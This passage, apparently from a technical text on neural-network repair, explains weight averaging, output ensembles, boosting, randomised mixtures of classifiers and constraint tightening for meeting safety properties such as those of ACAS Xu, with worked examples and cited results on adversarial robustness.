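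*Model soups* (2022) is the best-known evidence that such averaging works. It averages the weights of several models fine-tuned from one pretrained model, and the result is often more accurate than any of them. The merged model is no larger than a single original, so it takes no longer to run.

Evidence on safety behaviour is mixed. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) moved the weights of two instruction-tuned language models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B, back towards those of their base models. Scores on ToxiGen, a test for toxic text, fell to roughly the level of the base models, about 43% to 60%, while scores on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, hardly changed. The paper argues that any such merge is at least as safe as the base model. Averaging alone does not guarantee this, because in the |x| example the average is worse than both original networks.

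*A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) merged pairs of task-specific language models and found that the merged models still complied with almost no harmful requests when not under attack. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a merged model's safety may vary with its capability and recommends testing for this.

These results are averages over test prompts, whereas repair needs a bound that holds for every input in a region. After averaging the weights of several deep networks, one has to run the verifier again on the merged network. This is an ordinary verification problem because the merged network is the same size as each of the originals.

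### Averaging the outputs

Let fₜ(x) be the output of the network from round t, and let v(y, x) be the violation when the output at x is y, so that g(θₜ, x) = v(fₜ(x), x). The output ensemble is

f̄(x) = [f₁(x) + … + f_T(x)]/T.

If v is convex in y, Jensen's inequality gives

v(f̄(x), x) ≤ (1/T) Σₜ v(fₜ(x), x).

The right-hand side is the expected violation of the uniform mixture at x. Any bound on this violation therefore also holds for the ensemble, which involves no random draw. This is the ensemble theorem of Chen and colleagues. The inequality holds at every input, so a mixture that is ε-feasible in expectation on a whole region gives an ensemble that is ε-feasible on that region.

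The theorem requires convexity in the outputs, not in the weights. Any set of linear inequalities that must all hold meets this condition, as do the squared, hinge and cross-entropy losses. The order of the hidden neurons no longer matters, so the ensemble of the two |x| networks also computes |x|.

The theorem on mixtures assumes losses between 0 and 1, and the method used to scale them to that range matters. Setting negative violations to zero and dividing all violations by a constant both keep the losses convex, but cutting violations off at 1 does not. Suppose the output must be at most 0, and nine networks output −1 while a tenth outputs 100. With violations cut off at 1, the mixture's average violation is only 0.1, but the ensemble outputs 9.1. Without the cut-off, the average violation is 10, which bounds the ensemble's violation of 9.1.

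The ensemble often does much better than the bound. For a squared loss with target y, the difference is exactly the spread of the outputs:

‖f̄(x) − y‖² = (1/T) Σₜ ‖fₜ(x) − y‖² − (1/T) Σₜ ‖fₜ(x) − f̄(x)‖².

Cross-entropy behaves similarly because it penalises confident mistakes heavily. If one network gives the correct digit a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.01, their losses are 0.11 and 4.61, an average of 2.36. Averaging their probabilities gives 0.455, for a loss of 0.79. This helps explain why the ensemble did so much better than the mixture on corrupted digits.

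### Requirements with an "or"

The guarantee fails for properties that allow several alternatives. φ₃, the third of the ten ACAS Xu properties, covers an intruder directly ahead that is flying towards the system's own aircraft. "Clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score there, or the system would advise it. At least one of the other four actions must score lower, so the violation is

min(y₂, y₃, y₄, y₅) − y₁,

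which, like the violation of φ₂, is concave in the scores.

Suppose one network gives "clear of conflict" and two alternatives the scores (1, 0, 3), another gives them (1, 3, 0), and both give the remaining actions high scores. Both networks meet φ₃ with a margin of 1. Their average is (1, 1.5, 1.5), so the ensemble advises the pilot to keep course towards the intruder and violates φ₃ by 0.5.

If every network satisfies a property at x, the ensemble is guaranteed to satisfy it only when the set of permitted outputs is convex. φ₃ permits any output in at least one of four half-spaces, and this set is not convex. The ensemble can fail only where the networks disagree on which alternative scores below "clear of conflict", because an alternative that scores below it in every network also does so in the average. As in single-layer repair, fixing one alternative at each input for all the networks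 forces them to agree.

Voting on the advice avoids the problem in this example. The first network votes for the second action and the other network votes for the third. Neither votes for "clear of conflict", so it cannot win. It also cannot win with any larger number of networks if all of them satisfy φ₃ at that input.

When some networks violate φ₃, the voting rule can determine whether the combined network satisfies it. For example, if 40% vote for "clear of conflict", 30% for weak left and 30% for weak right, "clear of conflict" gets the most votes even though 60% of the networks comply. Because the compliant networks can split their votes among four other actions, "clear of conflict" is certain to lose only if more than 80% of the networks comply. In a two-stage vote, a simple majority of compliant networks is enough. The networks first vote on whether to advise "clear of conflict" and,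 if a majority rejects it, choose among the other four actions.

### Boosting as the same game

Boosting can combine networks that do only slightly better than guessing into a vote that is right on every training input. Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, derive boosting from the game between an adversary who weights constraints and a trainer who responds to the weights. Each of the N inputs has one of two labels. The trainer must return a network whose weighted error is at most 1/2 − γ, for some γ > 0, and the networks vote at the end.

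Suppose there are three inputs and three networks, each wrong on just one input, and a different one for each network. For any weights on the inputs that sum to 1, the network that errs on the input with the smallest weight has a weighted error of at most 1/3. A uniform mixture of the networks errs on each input a third of the time, but the majority vote is right on all three inputs because only one network errs on each.

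By the minimax theorem, a trainer can always reach an error of 1/2 − γ if and only if some mixture of networks errs with probability at most 1/2 − γ on every input. So γ is the margin by which the best mixture keeps the share of wrong networks below half on every input.

The regret bound for exponential weights gives the number of rounds. Let the loss at an input be 1 if the network is wrong there and 0 if it is right. If every weighted error is at most 1/3, the share of networks that are wrong at any given input is at most

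1/3 + √(log N / (2T)).

This is below 1/2 once T exceeds 18 log N, where log is the natural logarithm. For a million inputs, that means 249 rounds. Freund and Schapire's more conservative constants for a simple majority would require about 1,990.

In practice people mostly use AdaBoost, which Freund and Schapire introduced in 1995. Each round has three steps:

1. The trainer returns a network, and the algorithm measures its weighted error eₜ.
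2. The network receives a voting weight of cₜ = ½ log((1 − eₜ)/eₜ), so more accurate networks count for more.
3. The algorithm multiplies the weight of each input by exp(cₜ) if the network was wrong there and by exp(−cₜ) if it was right, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

If eₜ = 1/3, the weight of each misclassified input doubles relative to the weights of the correctly classified inputs. Under the new weights the same network has an error of exactly 1/2, so the trainer cannot make progress by returning it again.

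*The Boosting Approach to Machine Learning* (Schapire, 2002) gives a short proof that this works. The labels are +1 and −1, and F(x) is the weighted sum of the votes at x. If the vote is wrong at an input with label y, then exp(−yF(x)) is at least 1, so the fraction of inputs the vote gets wrong is at most the average of exp(−yF(x)) over all N inputs. This average equals the product of the rescaling factors 2√(eₜ(1 − eₜ)) from step 3. If no error exceeds 1/2 − γ, the product is at most exp(−2γ²T). The fraction of errors is a multiple of 1/N, so it must be zero once the bound falls below 1/N. With γ = 1/6, this again takes 18 log N rounds. For a million inputs, using the exact product instead of the exponential reduces the number of rounds from 249 to 235. AdaBoost also does not require γ in advance.

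Boosting requires much less of the training oracle than the mixture theorem does. The oracle doesn't have to find a nearly optimal network, and we can measure its weighted error directly after each round, so the guarantee doesn't depend on an unproved assumption about gradient descent. If training gets stuck at an error of 1/2 or more, we can see that the run has failed.

If every available network has a weighted error of at least 1/2 under the same weighting of the inputs, no weighted majority of those networks can be strictly right on every input. Any combination of them has an average error of at least 1/2 under that weighting, so on some input at least half of the votes are wrong. With ordinary training, one cannot tell this case from a run that got stuck.

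To cover a whole region instead of N separate inputs, one can divide it into N cells and count a network as wrong on a cell if a verifier finds any violation there. If more than half of the networks satisfy the property throughout a cell, the vote is right at every point of the cell, so the same calculation applies with cells in place of inputs. An early-exit oracle is enough because the weights depend only on whether a violation exists. But the trainer now has to produce networks that are right throughout cells carrying more than half of the weight, which is harder than being right at single points.

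Schapire reports that, in many experiments on ordinary test data, voting did not overfit after long runs, and the test error sometimes kept falling after the training error had reached zero. One bound on the error on new examples suggests that long runs should overfit, because it grows with the number of rounds. The proposed explanation is that further rounds increase the majority by which the vote is right. A bound based on the size of that majority does not depend on the number of rounds, though Schapire calls such bounds rather weak quantitatively.

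### Votes against attacks

The game has more constraints when an attacker can alter an input before the classifier sees it. *Learning and inference in the presence of corrupted inputs* (Feige, Mansour and Schapire, 2015) models an attacker who sees each input and replaces it with one of at most m corrupted versions. In the training game, the adversary keeps a weight for each corrupted version of each training example. When a classifier gets a version wrong, the adversary multiplies that version's weight by 1 + η and rescales the weights for that example. The training oracle then returns the classifier with the lowest weighted error.

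For a training set S with m versions of each example, Feige and colleagues prove that 4|S| log m / ε² rounds are enough. The uniform mixture of the classifiers then has a worst-case error on the training examples within ε of the best that any mixture can achieve. The factor |S| seems unnecessary, because with exponential weights the regret per round after T rounds is at most √(log m / (2T)) for each example separately, and averaging over examples does not increase it. So log m / (2ε²) rounds suffice. With 1,000 examples, 100 versions of each and ε = 0.1, the number of rounds falls from about 1.8 million to 231.

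A majority vote turns this mixture into a fixed classifier with at most twice the mixture's average worst-case error. To fool the vote, the attacker must find a version of the input that at least half of the classifiers get wrong, so the mixture's worst-case error on that example is at least 1/2. If the mixture's worst-case error averages 5% over the examples, the attacker can fool the vote on at most 10% of them.

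*Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2020) uses a learner not designed to resist attacks. It assumes that some classifier in the target class is right on every allowed perturbation of every example. The algorithm adds all these perturbations to the training set and runs boosting until at least 5/9 of the classifiers are right on each perturbed example. The paper quotes a bound of 112 log N rounds for N perturbed examples, while the calculation above gives 40.5 log N.

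Because the majority is 5/9, the algorithm can discard most of the classifiers. With constant probability, a random sample of them changes every vote share by less than 1/18, so every correct majority stays above 1/2. The required sample size depends on the complexity of the classifier class, not on the number of perturbations. To make the vote also robust on new examples, the algorithm runs a second layer of boosting around the first. The number of calls to the learner grows with the square of the logarithm of the number of perturbations per example, and Montasser and colleagues prove that some logarithmic dependence is unavoidable.

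That method cannot list the perturbations when there are infinitely many, as in a continuous region. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, solve this with a stronger oracle, which finds a classifier that is right on every perturbation of a given small set of examples. A finite training set has finitely many small subsets, so the oracle can return only finitely many different classifiers. The perturbations can then be divided into finitely many groups so that each classifier is either right on a whole group or wrong on all of it. Boosting therefore needs only one representative per group, because a majority vote that is right on the representatives is right on all the perturbations.

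The number of groups can be enormous, but the number of rounds depends only on its logarithm. The argument mainly proves what is possible. For deep networks, nobody could list the groups, and the oracle would itself have to solve a robust training problem.

### Why the vote may have to leave the original class

Montasser and colleagues also prove that for some classes, a learner that must return a member of the class cannot learn to resist attacks, however much data it has, but a learner that may return a vote can. These classes are simple by the usual measure, the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way. The class in their proof has a VC dimension of at most 1.

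The construction uses 3n data points, all with the correct label +1. The points are far enough apart that their sets of perturbations do not overlap. Each classifier outputs +1 almost everywhere but has n of these points as weak spots. It wrongly outputs −1 on one perturbation of each weak spot, and no other classifier is wrong on that perturbation. The class contains a classifier for every choice of n weak spots.

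Suppose that one classifier has no weak spots among the 2n points that occur in the data. A learner sees n random examples and must choose a classifier. It can avoid weak spots at the points it has seen, but at least 2n points remain. At least half of these occur in the data, and the learner cannot determine which. On average, at least n/2 of the chosen classifier's weak spots are therefore among the 2n real points, so an attacker can fool it on an average of at least a quarter of the data. Montasser and colleagues state the result as a probability of at least 1/7 that the attacker succeeds on more than an eighth of the data. Such a class exists for any sample size, and combining the classes for all sample sizes gives a single class on which every learner of this kind fails.

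A majority vote solves the same problem with almost no learning. No two classifiers err at the same perturbation, so the majority vote of any three different classifiers is correct on every perturbation. This vote outputs +1 for every input, which no single classifier in the class does.

Montasser and colleagues prove that, for every class of finite VC dimension, boosting can learn a robust majority vote if some classifier in the class is robust, though the number of examples may be exponential in the VC dimension. Their impossibility result concerns generalisation from a sample, so it does not apply directly to repair, where the whole region is known in advance. Repair may still require a combination of networks, as with the three networks that are each wrong on a different input, or a combination may be much easier to find than a single network. How serious this restriction is depends on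 how one defines the class, because a combination of small networks is itself one network in a class of larger networks.

### When most inputs are not robust

Boosting against attacks needs classifiers that are robust on more than half of the data under any weights the adversary chooses. In *Boosting Barely Robust Learners*, Blum, Montasser and colleagues (2022) cite a leaderboard on which the best classifiers at the time resisted attacks on about 66% of CIFAR-10 images and 38% of ImageNet images. The ImageNet figure is too low even before any reweighting. Blum and colleagues prove that robustness on exactly half of the data may not be enough for any boosting method.

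Boosting becomes possible again if the classifiers are robust to larger perturbations, even on a small share β of the data. If an attacker can move an input by up to r, each classifier must be robust up to 2r on a share β of the inputs that earlier classifiers do not yet cover, and must have a low error on unaltered inputs. Blum and colleagues combine the classifiers in a cascade. For an input z, the cascade tests whether the first classifier gives the same label to every point within r of z, where the original input must lie. If so, the cascade returns that label. Otherwise, it passes z to the next classifier.

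The factor of two ensures that a classifier answers wherever it is robust. If the original input was x, every point within r of z is within 2r of x, where the classifier's label does not change. The answer is the label the classifier gives x, because x is one of the points it checks. Each new classifier multiplies the uncovered share of the data by 1 − β, so log(2/ε)/β classifiers leave at most ε/2 uncovered. With β = 10% and a target error of 10%, that takes 30 classifiers.

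A cascade of neural networks would be slow to run. Checking that a network gives the same label throughout a ball is a verification problem, and the cascade has to solve at least one for every input.

### Verifying an ensemble

An output ensemble of T networks is itself a neural network, built by placing the networks side by side, with no connections between their hidden layers, and dividing the weights of their last layers by T. If the individual networks end in a linear layer, the ensemble needs no extra layer. Averaging probabilities instead, as Chen and colleagues do, adds a layer on top.

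A verifier for ReLU networks can therefore check an ensemble of scores without modification. But an ensemble of 50 ACAS Xu networks has 15,000 ReLU neurons, compared with 300 for a single network. Running the ensemble takes about 50 times the computation of running one network. Verification time can grow much faster, because the number of possible on-off patterns grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

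For a convex property, one can check the networks separately instead. At any input, the ensemble's violation is at most the average of the individual violations, so its worst violation on the region is at most the average of the networks' worst violations. Computing this bound takes T verifier calls on networks of the original size. If every network satisfies the property on the whole region, so does the ensemble.

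The separate checks can give a very loose bound, because different networks may have their worst inputs in different places. Suppose two networks have violations x and −x for an input x between −1 and 1. Each has a worst violation of 1, so the separate checks give a bound of 1, although the ensemble's violation is zero everywhere. Dividing the interval into 100 equal pieces and checking both networks on each piece lowers the bound to 0.01 but takes 200 calls. The number of pieces grows exponentially with the input dimension, so at some point it becomes better to check the ensemble as one large network.

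Checking each classifier separately also works for votes, and can succeed where averaging fails. Suppose a verifier has computed, for each of three classifiers, a lower bound on how far the correct label's score exceeds all others throughout a cell. A positive bound proves that the classifier is right everywhere in the cell. The table shows what the three bounds imply for averaging and for voting.

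| Lower bounds on the three margins | Bound on the averaged margin | Averaged scores | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, −1 | 4/3 | proved right | proved right |
| 0.5, 0.5, −3 | −2/3 | not proved | proved right |
| 3, −1, −1 | 1/3 | proved right | not proved |

The vote does not depend on how badly the third classifier fails in the second row, while in the third row one very confident classifier helps the average. A verifier that checks only whether each classifier is right is enough for the vote, but the average requires bounds on the scores, which an early-exit oracle does not supply when it finds a violation.

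## Drawing one of the networks at random for each input

The simplest way to use a mixture is to draw one of its networks at random for each input and return that network's answer. This takes no more computation than running a single network, and the theorem on mixtures applies directly. But a safety specification applies to the network that answers, not to the average over the draw.

### What the guarantee covers

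For the uniform mixture of θ₁, …, θ_T, the guarantee is

(1/T) Σₜ g(θₜ, x) ≤ ε for every x in X.

It fixes an input and then averages over the networks. A verifier instead checks that one network θ has g(θ, x) ≤ 0 for every x in X.

A mixture can meet the guarantee even if all its networks fail the verifier's check. Suppose there are 100 networks and 100 inputs, and each network violates the property by 1 at a different input and by 0 at the other 99. The expected violation is then 0.01 at every input, but every network has a worst-case violation of 1. Chen and colleagues' theorem bounds the largest expected loss, which is 0.01 here, but not the expected value of the largest loss, which is 1.

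A system that draws a new network for each input therefore has a 1% chance of failing on any given input. If it instead draws one network at the start and keeps it, some input will always make it fail.

### Violations that cancel

Suppose nine networks have a violation of −1 at some input and a tenth has a violation of 9. The average is 0, so the mixture satisfies the constraint in expectation, although one answer in ten breaks the property badly. The Lagrangian method of Cotter and colleagues permits this because its guarantee averages signed violations. Averaging is reasonable for some of their constraints, which concern rates in a population, because one model's surplus can make up for another's deficit. In collision avoidance, nine safe answers do not make up for a dangerous one. The losses of Chen and colleagues lie between 0 and 1, so they cannot cancel each other.

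Penalising only the positive part of the violation, max(0, g), fixes this. In the example, that part averages 0.9. If its expected value at an input is at most ε, then by Markov's inequality a violation of s or more has probability at most ε/s, because each such draw adds at least s to the sum being averaged. With ε = 0.01, a violation of 1 or more has probability at most 1%, and a violation of 0.1 or more at most 10%.

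This does not limit the probability of very small violations, since every network could violate the property by 0.01. To cover those, one can penalise max(0, g + s) instead. Any network that violates the property at all then has a penalty above s, so the probability of any violation is at most ε/s. But training then has to find networks that satisfy the property with a margin of about s.

Positive parts also weaken the Lagrangian method's bound on the multipliers. The bound relies on a network whose violations are all below −γ, and no such network exists because a positive part is never negative. Requiring only max(0, g) ≤ c for a small allowance c restores the bound, since any network that satisfies the property then has a margin of c. This margin replaces γ, so a smaller c requires a larger R and more rounds.

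Cotter and colleagues raise another objection to such penalties. When a constraint is an average over a data set, checking whether it is positive requires going through all the data, which rules out fast updates from small batches. This objection does not apply to a constraint on a single input.

The loss can also count failures directly, with a value of 1 if the network breaks the property and 0 otherwise. The expected loss is then the probability of failure. Gradient descent cannot use this loss because it is flat almost everywhere. Cotter and colleagues solve this problem with "proxy constraints". The trainer uses a smooth upper bound on each constraint, while the adversary adjusts the constraint weights using the original count, since it needs only the constraint's value and not its gradient.

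The game is then no longer zero-sum, because the players have different losses. The adversary needs low swap regret as well as low ordinary regret, meaning that no rule of the form "whenever you put weight on constraint i, put it on constraint j instead" would have done much better. The resulting mixture nearly satisfies the original constraints in expectation, and its expected performance loss is close to that of the best network that satisfies the stricter, smooth constraints.

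### Repeated queries and failure rates

If each answer fails with probability 1%, the chance of at least one failure in 100 independent draws is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic* (Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta, 2019) gives the example of a spam filter that rejects a message 99% of the time. A spammer who sends hundreds of copies can expect some to get through. With 300 copies, the chance that at least one does is 95%. A deterministic filter would give every copy the same answer.

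Safety engineers work with much smaller probabilities. Under certification guidance for large passenger aircraft, a catastrophic failure should have a probability of about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. For the most critical functions in cars, ISO 26262 sets a target of less than 10⁻⁸ per hour for random hardware failures. These targets don't apply to software, which the standards regulate through the development process, but a mixture of networks fails at random, as hardware does.

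The error in the basic mixture bound shrinks like 1/√T, so reaching an error of ε takes about 1/ε² rounds, ignoring constants. An error of 10⁻⁸ takes 10¹⁶ rounds, and 10⁻⁹ takes 10¹⁸, which is 32 billion years at one round per second. If the system queries the mixture once per second and a single wrong answer is catastrophic, the target for each query is 2.8 × 10⁻¹³, which takes about 10²⁵ rounds. These figures assume that the aircraft is always at the worst input, so the real failure rate would be lower.

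Even without the bound, randomisation cannot achieve such rates with a realistic number of networks. In a uniform mixture of T networks, the probability of failure at an input is a multiple of 1/T. If this probability is below 10⁻⁹ at every input and T is less than a billion, it must be zero, so every network satisfies the property at every input. Any one of them would then be an exact repair, and the random draw would be unnecessary.

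### Reducing a mixture to a few networks

Storing and testing hundreds of networks is impractical, so Cotter and colleagues use a linear program to discard most of them. They first measure the performance loss J and the m violations of each of the T networks. The program then finds probabilities p₁, …, p_T, which are nonnegative and add up to 1, that

minimise Σₜ pₜ J(θₜ) subject to Σₜ pₜ gᵢ(θₜ) ≤ ε for i = 1, …, m.

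If ε is the bound that the original mixture satisfies, that mixture is permitted, so the best permitted choice is at least as good.

The program has an optimal solution at a corner of the permitted set. At a corner in T dimensions, at least T of the constraints hold with equality. One of these is that the probabilities add up to 1, and at most m are limits on the violations. The remaining constraints, at least T − m − 1, must have the form pₜ = 0. So at most m + 1 networks keep a positive probability, and fewer if some limits on the violations do not hold with equality. In practice, Cotter and colleagues search for the smallest ε for which the program has a solution.

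In repair, m is the number of inputs on the list. If the list has a million inputs and the mixture has 1,000 networks, the limit of m + 1 networks doesn't guarantee a smaller mixture, although the program may still discard most of the networks when few constraints are tight. The new mixture's bound covers only the listed inputs, so a verifier has to check the rest of the region again. Positive and negative violations can still cancel unless the program uses only the positive parts.

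Cotter and colleagues tested the program in two experiments. In the one on corrupted digits, the program kept a single network, although the theory allowed up to five. That network had a training error of 0.01% or less on each data set, so mixing several networks could have lowered that error only slightly.

The other experiment trained linear models to predict from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. It used 32,561 records for training and validation and 16,281 for testing. Among actual high earners, the model had to identify women, men, Black people and white people each at no less than 95% of the overall rate. Training ran for 5,000 steps and saved a model every 50 steps. The last two columns of the table give the ratio of each group's rate to the overall rate on the test data.

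| Method | Models | Test error | Women | Black people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 1 | 14.2% | 89.5% | 81.6% |
| Smooth constraints for both players, uniform mixture | 100 | 16.3% | 114% | 126% |
| Smooth constraints for both players, after the linear program | 3 | 15.5% | 106% | 111% |
| Proxy constraints, uniform mixture | 100 | 14.4% | 94.1% | 94.9% |
| Proxy constraints, after the linear program | 3 | 14.2% | 94.4% | 94.9% |

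With proxy constraints, the three remaining models made no more errors than the unconstrained model. They met all four constraints on the training data, with ratios of 95.0% for women and Black people, but narrowly missed the constraints for these two groups on the test data. When both players used the smooth constraints, the mixtures met every constraint on the test data but made more errors, because the smooth constraints are stricter than the original ones.

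### The dispute over randomised defences

Researchers disagree about whether randomisation protects image classifiers against attacks. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) argue that it does. They study an attacker who incurs a small penalty for each input they alter, and so alters only inputs where the attack will work. They prove that no deterministic classifier and attack are best responses to each other. They also prove that one can improve on any deterministic classifier by sometimes using a second one instead, chosen as the best response to the optimal attack on the first. An attack that works on one of the two tends to fail on the other.

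Their experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained one network on attacked images in the usual way and a second on images altered to fool the first. For each input, they drew the second network with 20% probability. Under a gradient attack that could change each colour value by up to about 3% of its range, the mixture classified 55% of the images correctly, compared with 42% for the first network alone. On unaltered images, the mixture's accuracy was 80%, compared with 83% for the first network.

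Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, dropped the penalty and let the attacker randomise too. In their introductory example, the inputs lie on a line, half at 0 with the label −1 and a quarter each at −1 and 1 with the label +1. The attacker can move any input by up to 1. One classifier answers +1 only to the left of −1/2, and the other only to the right of 1/2. The attacker can make either classifier wrong on all the data. If the defender draws one of the two with equal probability, the attacker can still move an input from 0 to −1 or to 1, but each move fools only one classifier, so the error rate falls from 1 to 3/4.

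They prove that when both sides can randomise, the attacker gains nothing from knowing the defender's probabilities. But in the example, an attacker who sees which network was drawn would push the error rate back to 1.

For a fixed list of L classifiers, the worst-case error is convex in the probabilities of drawing each one, even if the classifiers are deep networks. A defender can therefore adjust the probabilities with online gradient steps against a worst-case oracle, with an error that shrinks like √(L/T) after T steps. In practice, Meunier and colleagues replaced the oracle with a gradient attack and trained the networks at the same time. On CIFAR-10, their mixtures beat a single network by just over one percentage point, and a mixture of two took about four times as long to train.

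The large gain that Pinot and colleagues measured did not hold under a better attack. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed that the usual test is flawed because it follows the gradient of the average loss over the networks, and the gradients of different networks can cancel. In the example on the line, the two gradients at 0 are equal and opposite, so a gradient attack that starts there never moves, although a step of 1 in either direction would fool one of the classifiers.

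Their own attack, ARC, takes the networks one at a time, starting with the most probable. It estimates the smallest change to the input that would change each network's answer and combines it with the changes made so far. It keeps the result if the mixture's expected accuracy does not rise. For linear classifiers, they prove that if every network classifies the original input correctly and some permitted change would make at least one misclassify it, ARC finds such a change. The usual attack does not have this guarantee.

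Dbouk and Shanbhag rebuilt the mixtures of Pinot and colleagues with five network designs. With one of these, ResNet-20, accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the usual attack was 45.7% for the single network and 61.1% for the mixture. Under ARC, the mixture's accuracy fell to 40.7%, and the mixture did worse than the single network with all five designs, on all four data sets and for both ways of measuring the size of a change. The best policy was to use the first network every time. Random restarts of the usual attack did not reveal the problem, and with ten restarts the mixture appeared slightly more robust, at 63.0%.

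Networks trained to differ from one another did even worse. Dbouk and Shanbhag tested a mixture of three networks, each of which resisted attacks on the other two about 87% of the time. The mixture's accuracy was 43.4% under the usual test but 14.9% under ARC. A gradient attack can only find counterexamples, so a high score under one attack does not establish that a mixture is robust.

In 2023 Lucas Gnecco-Heredia and colleagues proved that, for problems with two labels, some deterministic classifier is always at least as robust as a given mixture. Let h(x) be the probability that the mixture answers +1 at x. Each threshold r between 0 and 1 gives a deterministic classifier that answers +1 where h(x) > r. If the correct label is −1, the attacker does best against the mixture by choosing the permitted input with the largest h, and succeeds with probability equal to that largest value. An attack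 on the threshold classifier can succeed when r is below that value, which happens with the same probability if r is chosen uniformly at random. The argument for the other label is similar. The mixture's error rate under attack is therefore the average of the threshold classifiers' error rates under attack, so at least one threshold classifier does no worse than the mixture.

In the example on the line, a threshold below 1/2 gives an error rate of 1. A threshold of 1/2 or more gives a trivial classifier that always answers −1 and is wrong on half the data. The mixture's error rate is the average of these two rates, 3/4, so the trivial classifier beats the mixture.

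This result is consistent with the theorem of Pinot and colleagues, in which the attacker incurs a penalty for each attack. An attacker who sees a fixed threshold can avoid the penalty by skipping attacks that will fail, but against a mixture they incur it before they know the outcome. Mixtures can still be useful when the defender must choose from a limited class of networks, since the threshold classifier may lie outside that class. Evaluating the threshold classifier requires running every network in the mixture.

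Later work still favours randomisation mainly because it takes less computation to run. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a mixture to help, and a boosting method for training one. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) lists existing attacks and defences in a finite table and finds the best mixture of defences by linear programming. This mixture is optimal only against the attacks in the table, so a new attack such as ARC can still defeat it.

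### Making a mixture deterministic

Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta compare three ways to turn a randomised two-label classifier into a deterministic one. Let f(x) be the probability that the randomised classifier gives a positive answer on input x.

- Thresholding answers positively where f(x) > 1/2. For a mixture, this is a majority vote.
- Hashing computes a number between 0 and 1 from the input with a fixed scrambling function and answers positively if f(x) is at least that number. The same input always gets the same answer, but the answers look random across inputs.
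- Variable binning divides the inputs into clusters and each cluster into bins, one for each model. The size of a bin matches the model's probability, and that model answers every input in the bin.

The aim is to preserve averages over the data, such as error rates for whole groups of people. Thresholding can fail badly. If f(x) = 0.51 everywhere, thresholding always gives a positive answer, while the original classifier does so only 51% of the time. Hashing preserves averages well if the data are spread over many different inputs, with an error that falls like one over the square root of the number of inputs. No deterministic method can do well if a single input makes up much of the data and f is near 1/2 there.

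They tested the methods on six data sets with mixtures of three to five linear models, trained to have similar true positive rates in a protected group and in the whole population. Thresholding did poorly on three of the data sets. When the models predicted who would pass the bar exam, thresholding changed the sum of four true positive rates by 0.099 on test data, compared with 0.001 for hashing and less than 0.0005 for variable binning.

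*Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (2026) also uses the spread of the data, to convert randomised classifiers into deterministic ones with the same error guarantee. This works, for example, when the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution or are long enough strings of random bits. Strings of 17 bits are long enough for an accuracy and a failure probability of 0.01 each.

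Preserving averages is not enough for repair. If each network fails on a different 1% of the region, hashing gives a classifier that also fails on about 1% of the region, always at the same inputs, so a verifier would reject it. An attacker could also try many small variations of an input, like a spammer who adds spaces to a message, until one is assigned to a network that fails on it. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) addresses the related complaint that hashing treats similar people very differently. It finds that using one random threshold for all inputs treats similar inputs more alike but preserves averages less well.

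A majority vote is better suited to repair, because it is right wherever most of the networks are. For guarantees that hold only on average over the data, *A Framework for Bounding Deterministic Risk with PAC-Bayes* (2025) gives an exact relation between the mixture's error rate and that of any deterministic classifier. Let a be the mixture's error rate on the data where the deterministic classifier is wrong, and b its error rate where that classifier is right. Then, as long as a and b differ,

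deterministic error = (mixture error − b)/(a − b).

If the mixture's error rate is 5%, a = 0.6 and b = 0.02, the deterministic error rate is 5.2%. For a majority vote between two labels, a is at least 1/2, so the vote's error rate is at most twice the mixture's.

One can also get a single model by fixing the adversary's weights at their average and training once more against them. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) does this for fair classification, though the resulting model may lose some accuracy or slightly violate the constraints. The violation can be larger in a non-convex problem. In the earlier example with J(θ) = −θ², the retrained model violates a constraint by 1/2 for any choice of weights.

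## Obtaining one network that satisfies the property exactly

The averaged iterate may violate constraints by up to ε, and a mixture or a vote requires several networks. To obtain one network with no violations, the trainer can aim to satisfy the property with a margin, stop at the first network that a verifier accepts, keep the last network of the game, or compress an ensemble into a single network. In convex problems, the first two methods are guaranteed to work if some network satisfies the property with a positive margin. For deep networks, an exact guarantee requires a verifier to check the final network.

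### Training with a margin

Constraint tightening replaces g(θ, x) ≤ 0 with the stricter requirement g(θ, x) + γ ≤ 0. A network that violates the stricter constraint by at most γ meets the original one exactly. Suppose that g is convex in θ and that some network in K satisfies the stricter constraint on all of X. When the trainer learns online against a worst-case oracle, the averaged iterate then has

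g(θ̄, x) ≤ −γ + GD/√T for every x in X.

This is at most zero once T reaches G²D²/γ².

Adding a constant to g changes neither its gradients nor its worst inputs, so for a given T the trainer makes the same updates with or without tightening. The margin only determines how many rounds are needed. After G²D²/γ² rounds, the average of the recorded violations is also at most zero, so at least one of the individual networks has no violation, and the trainer could have stopped there.

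Tightening the constraint does change the run when a solver responds to an online adversary. Under the guarantee for this case, the average can violate the constraint by up to 2ε, so the solver must use g + 2ε ≤ 0 for the average to satisfy g ≤ 0. As before, g must be concave in x.

Requiring a margin can increase the performance loss J, but in a convex problem the increase is bounded. Let θ° be the best network when no margin is required, and let θ* be a network with a margin of γ₀. The network that lies a fraction γ/γ₀ of the way from θ° to θ* has a margin of at least γ, and its loss exceeds J(θ°) by at most (γ/γ₀)(J(θ*) − J(θ°)). With γ₀ = 0.1 and γ = 0.001, the increase is at most 1% of J(θ*) − J(θ°). But a margin of 0.001 takes 10,000 times as many rounds as a margin of 0.1.

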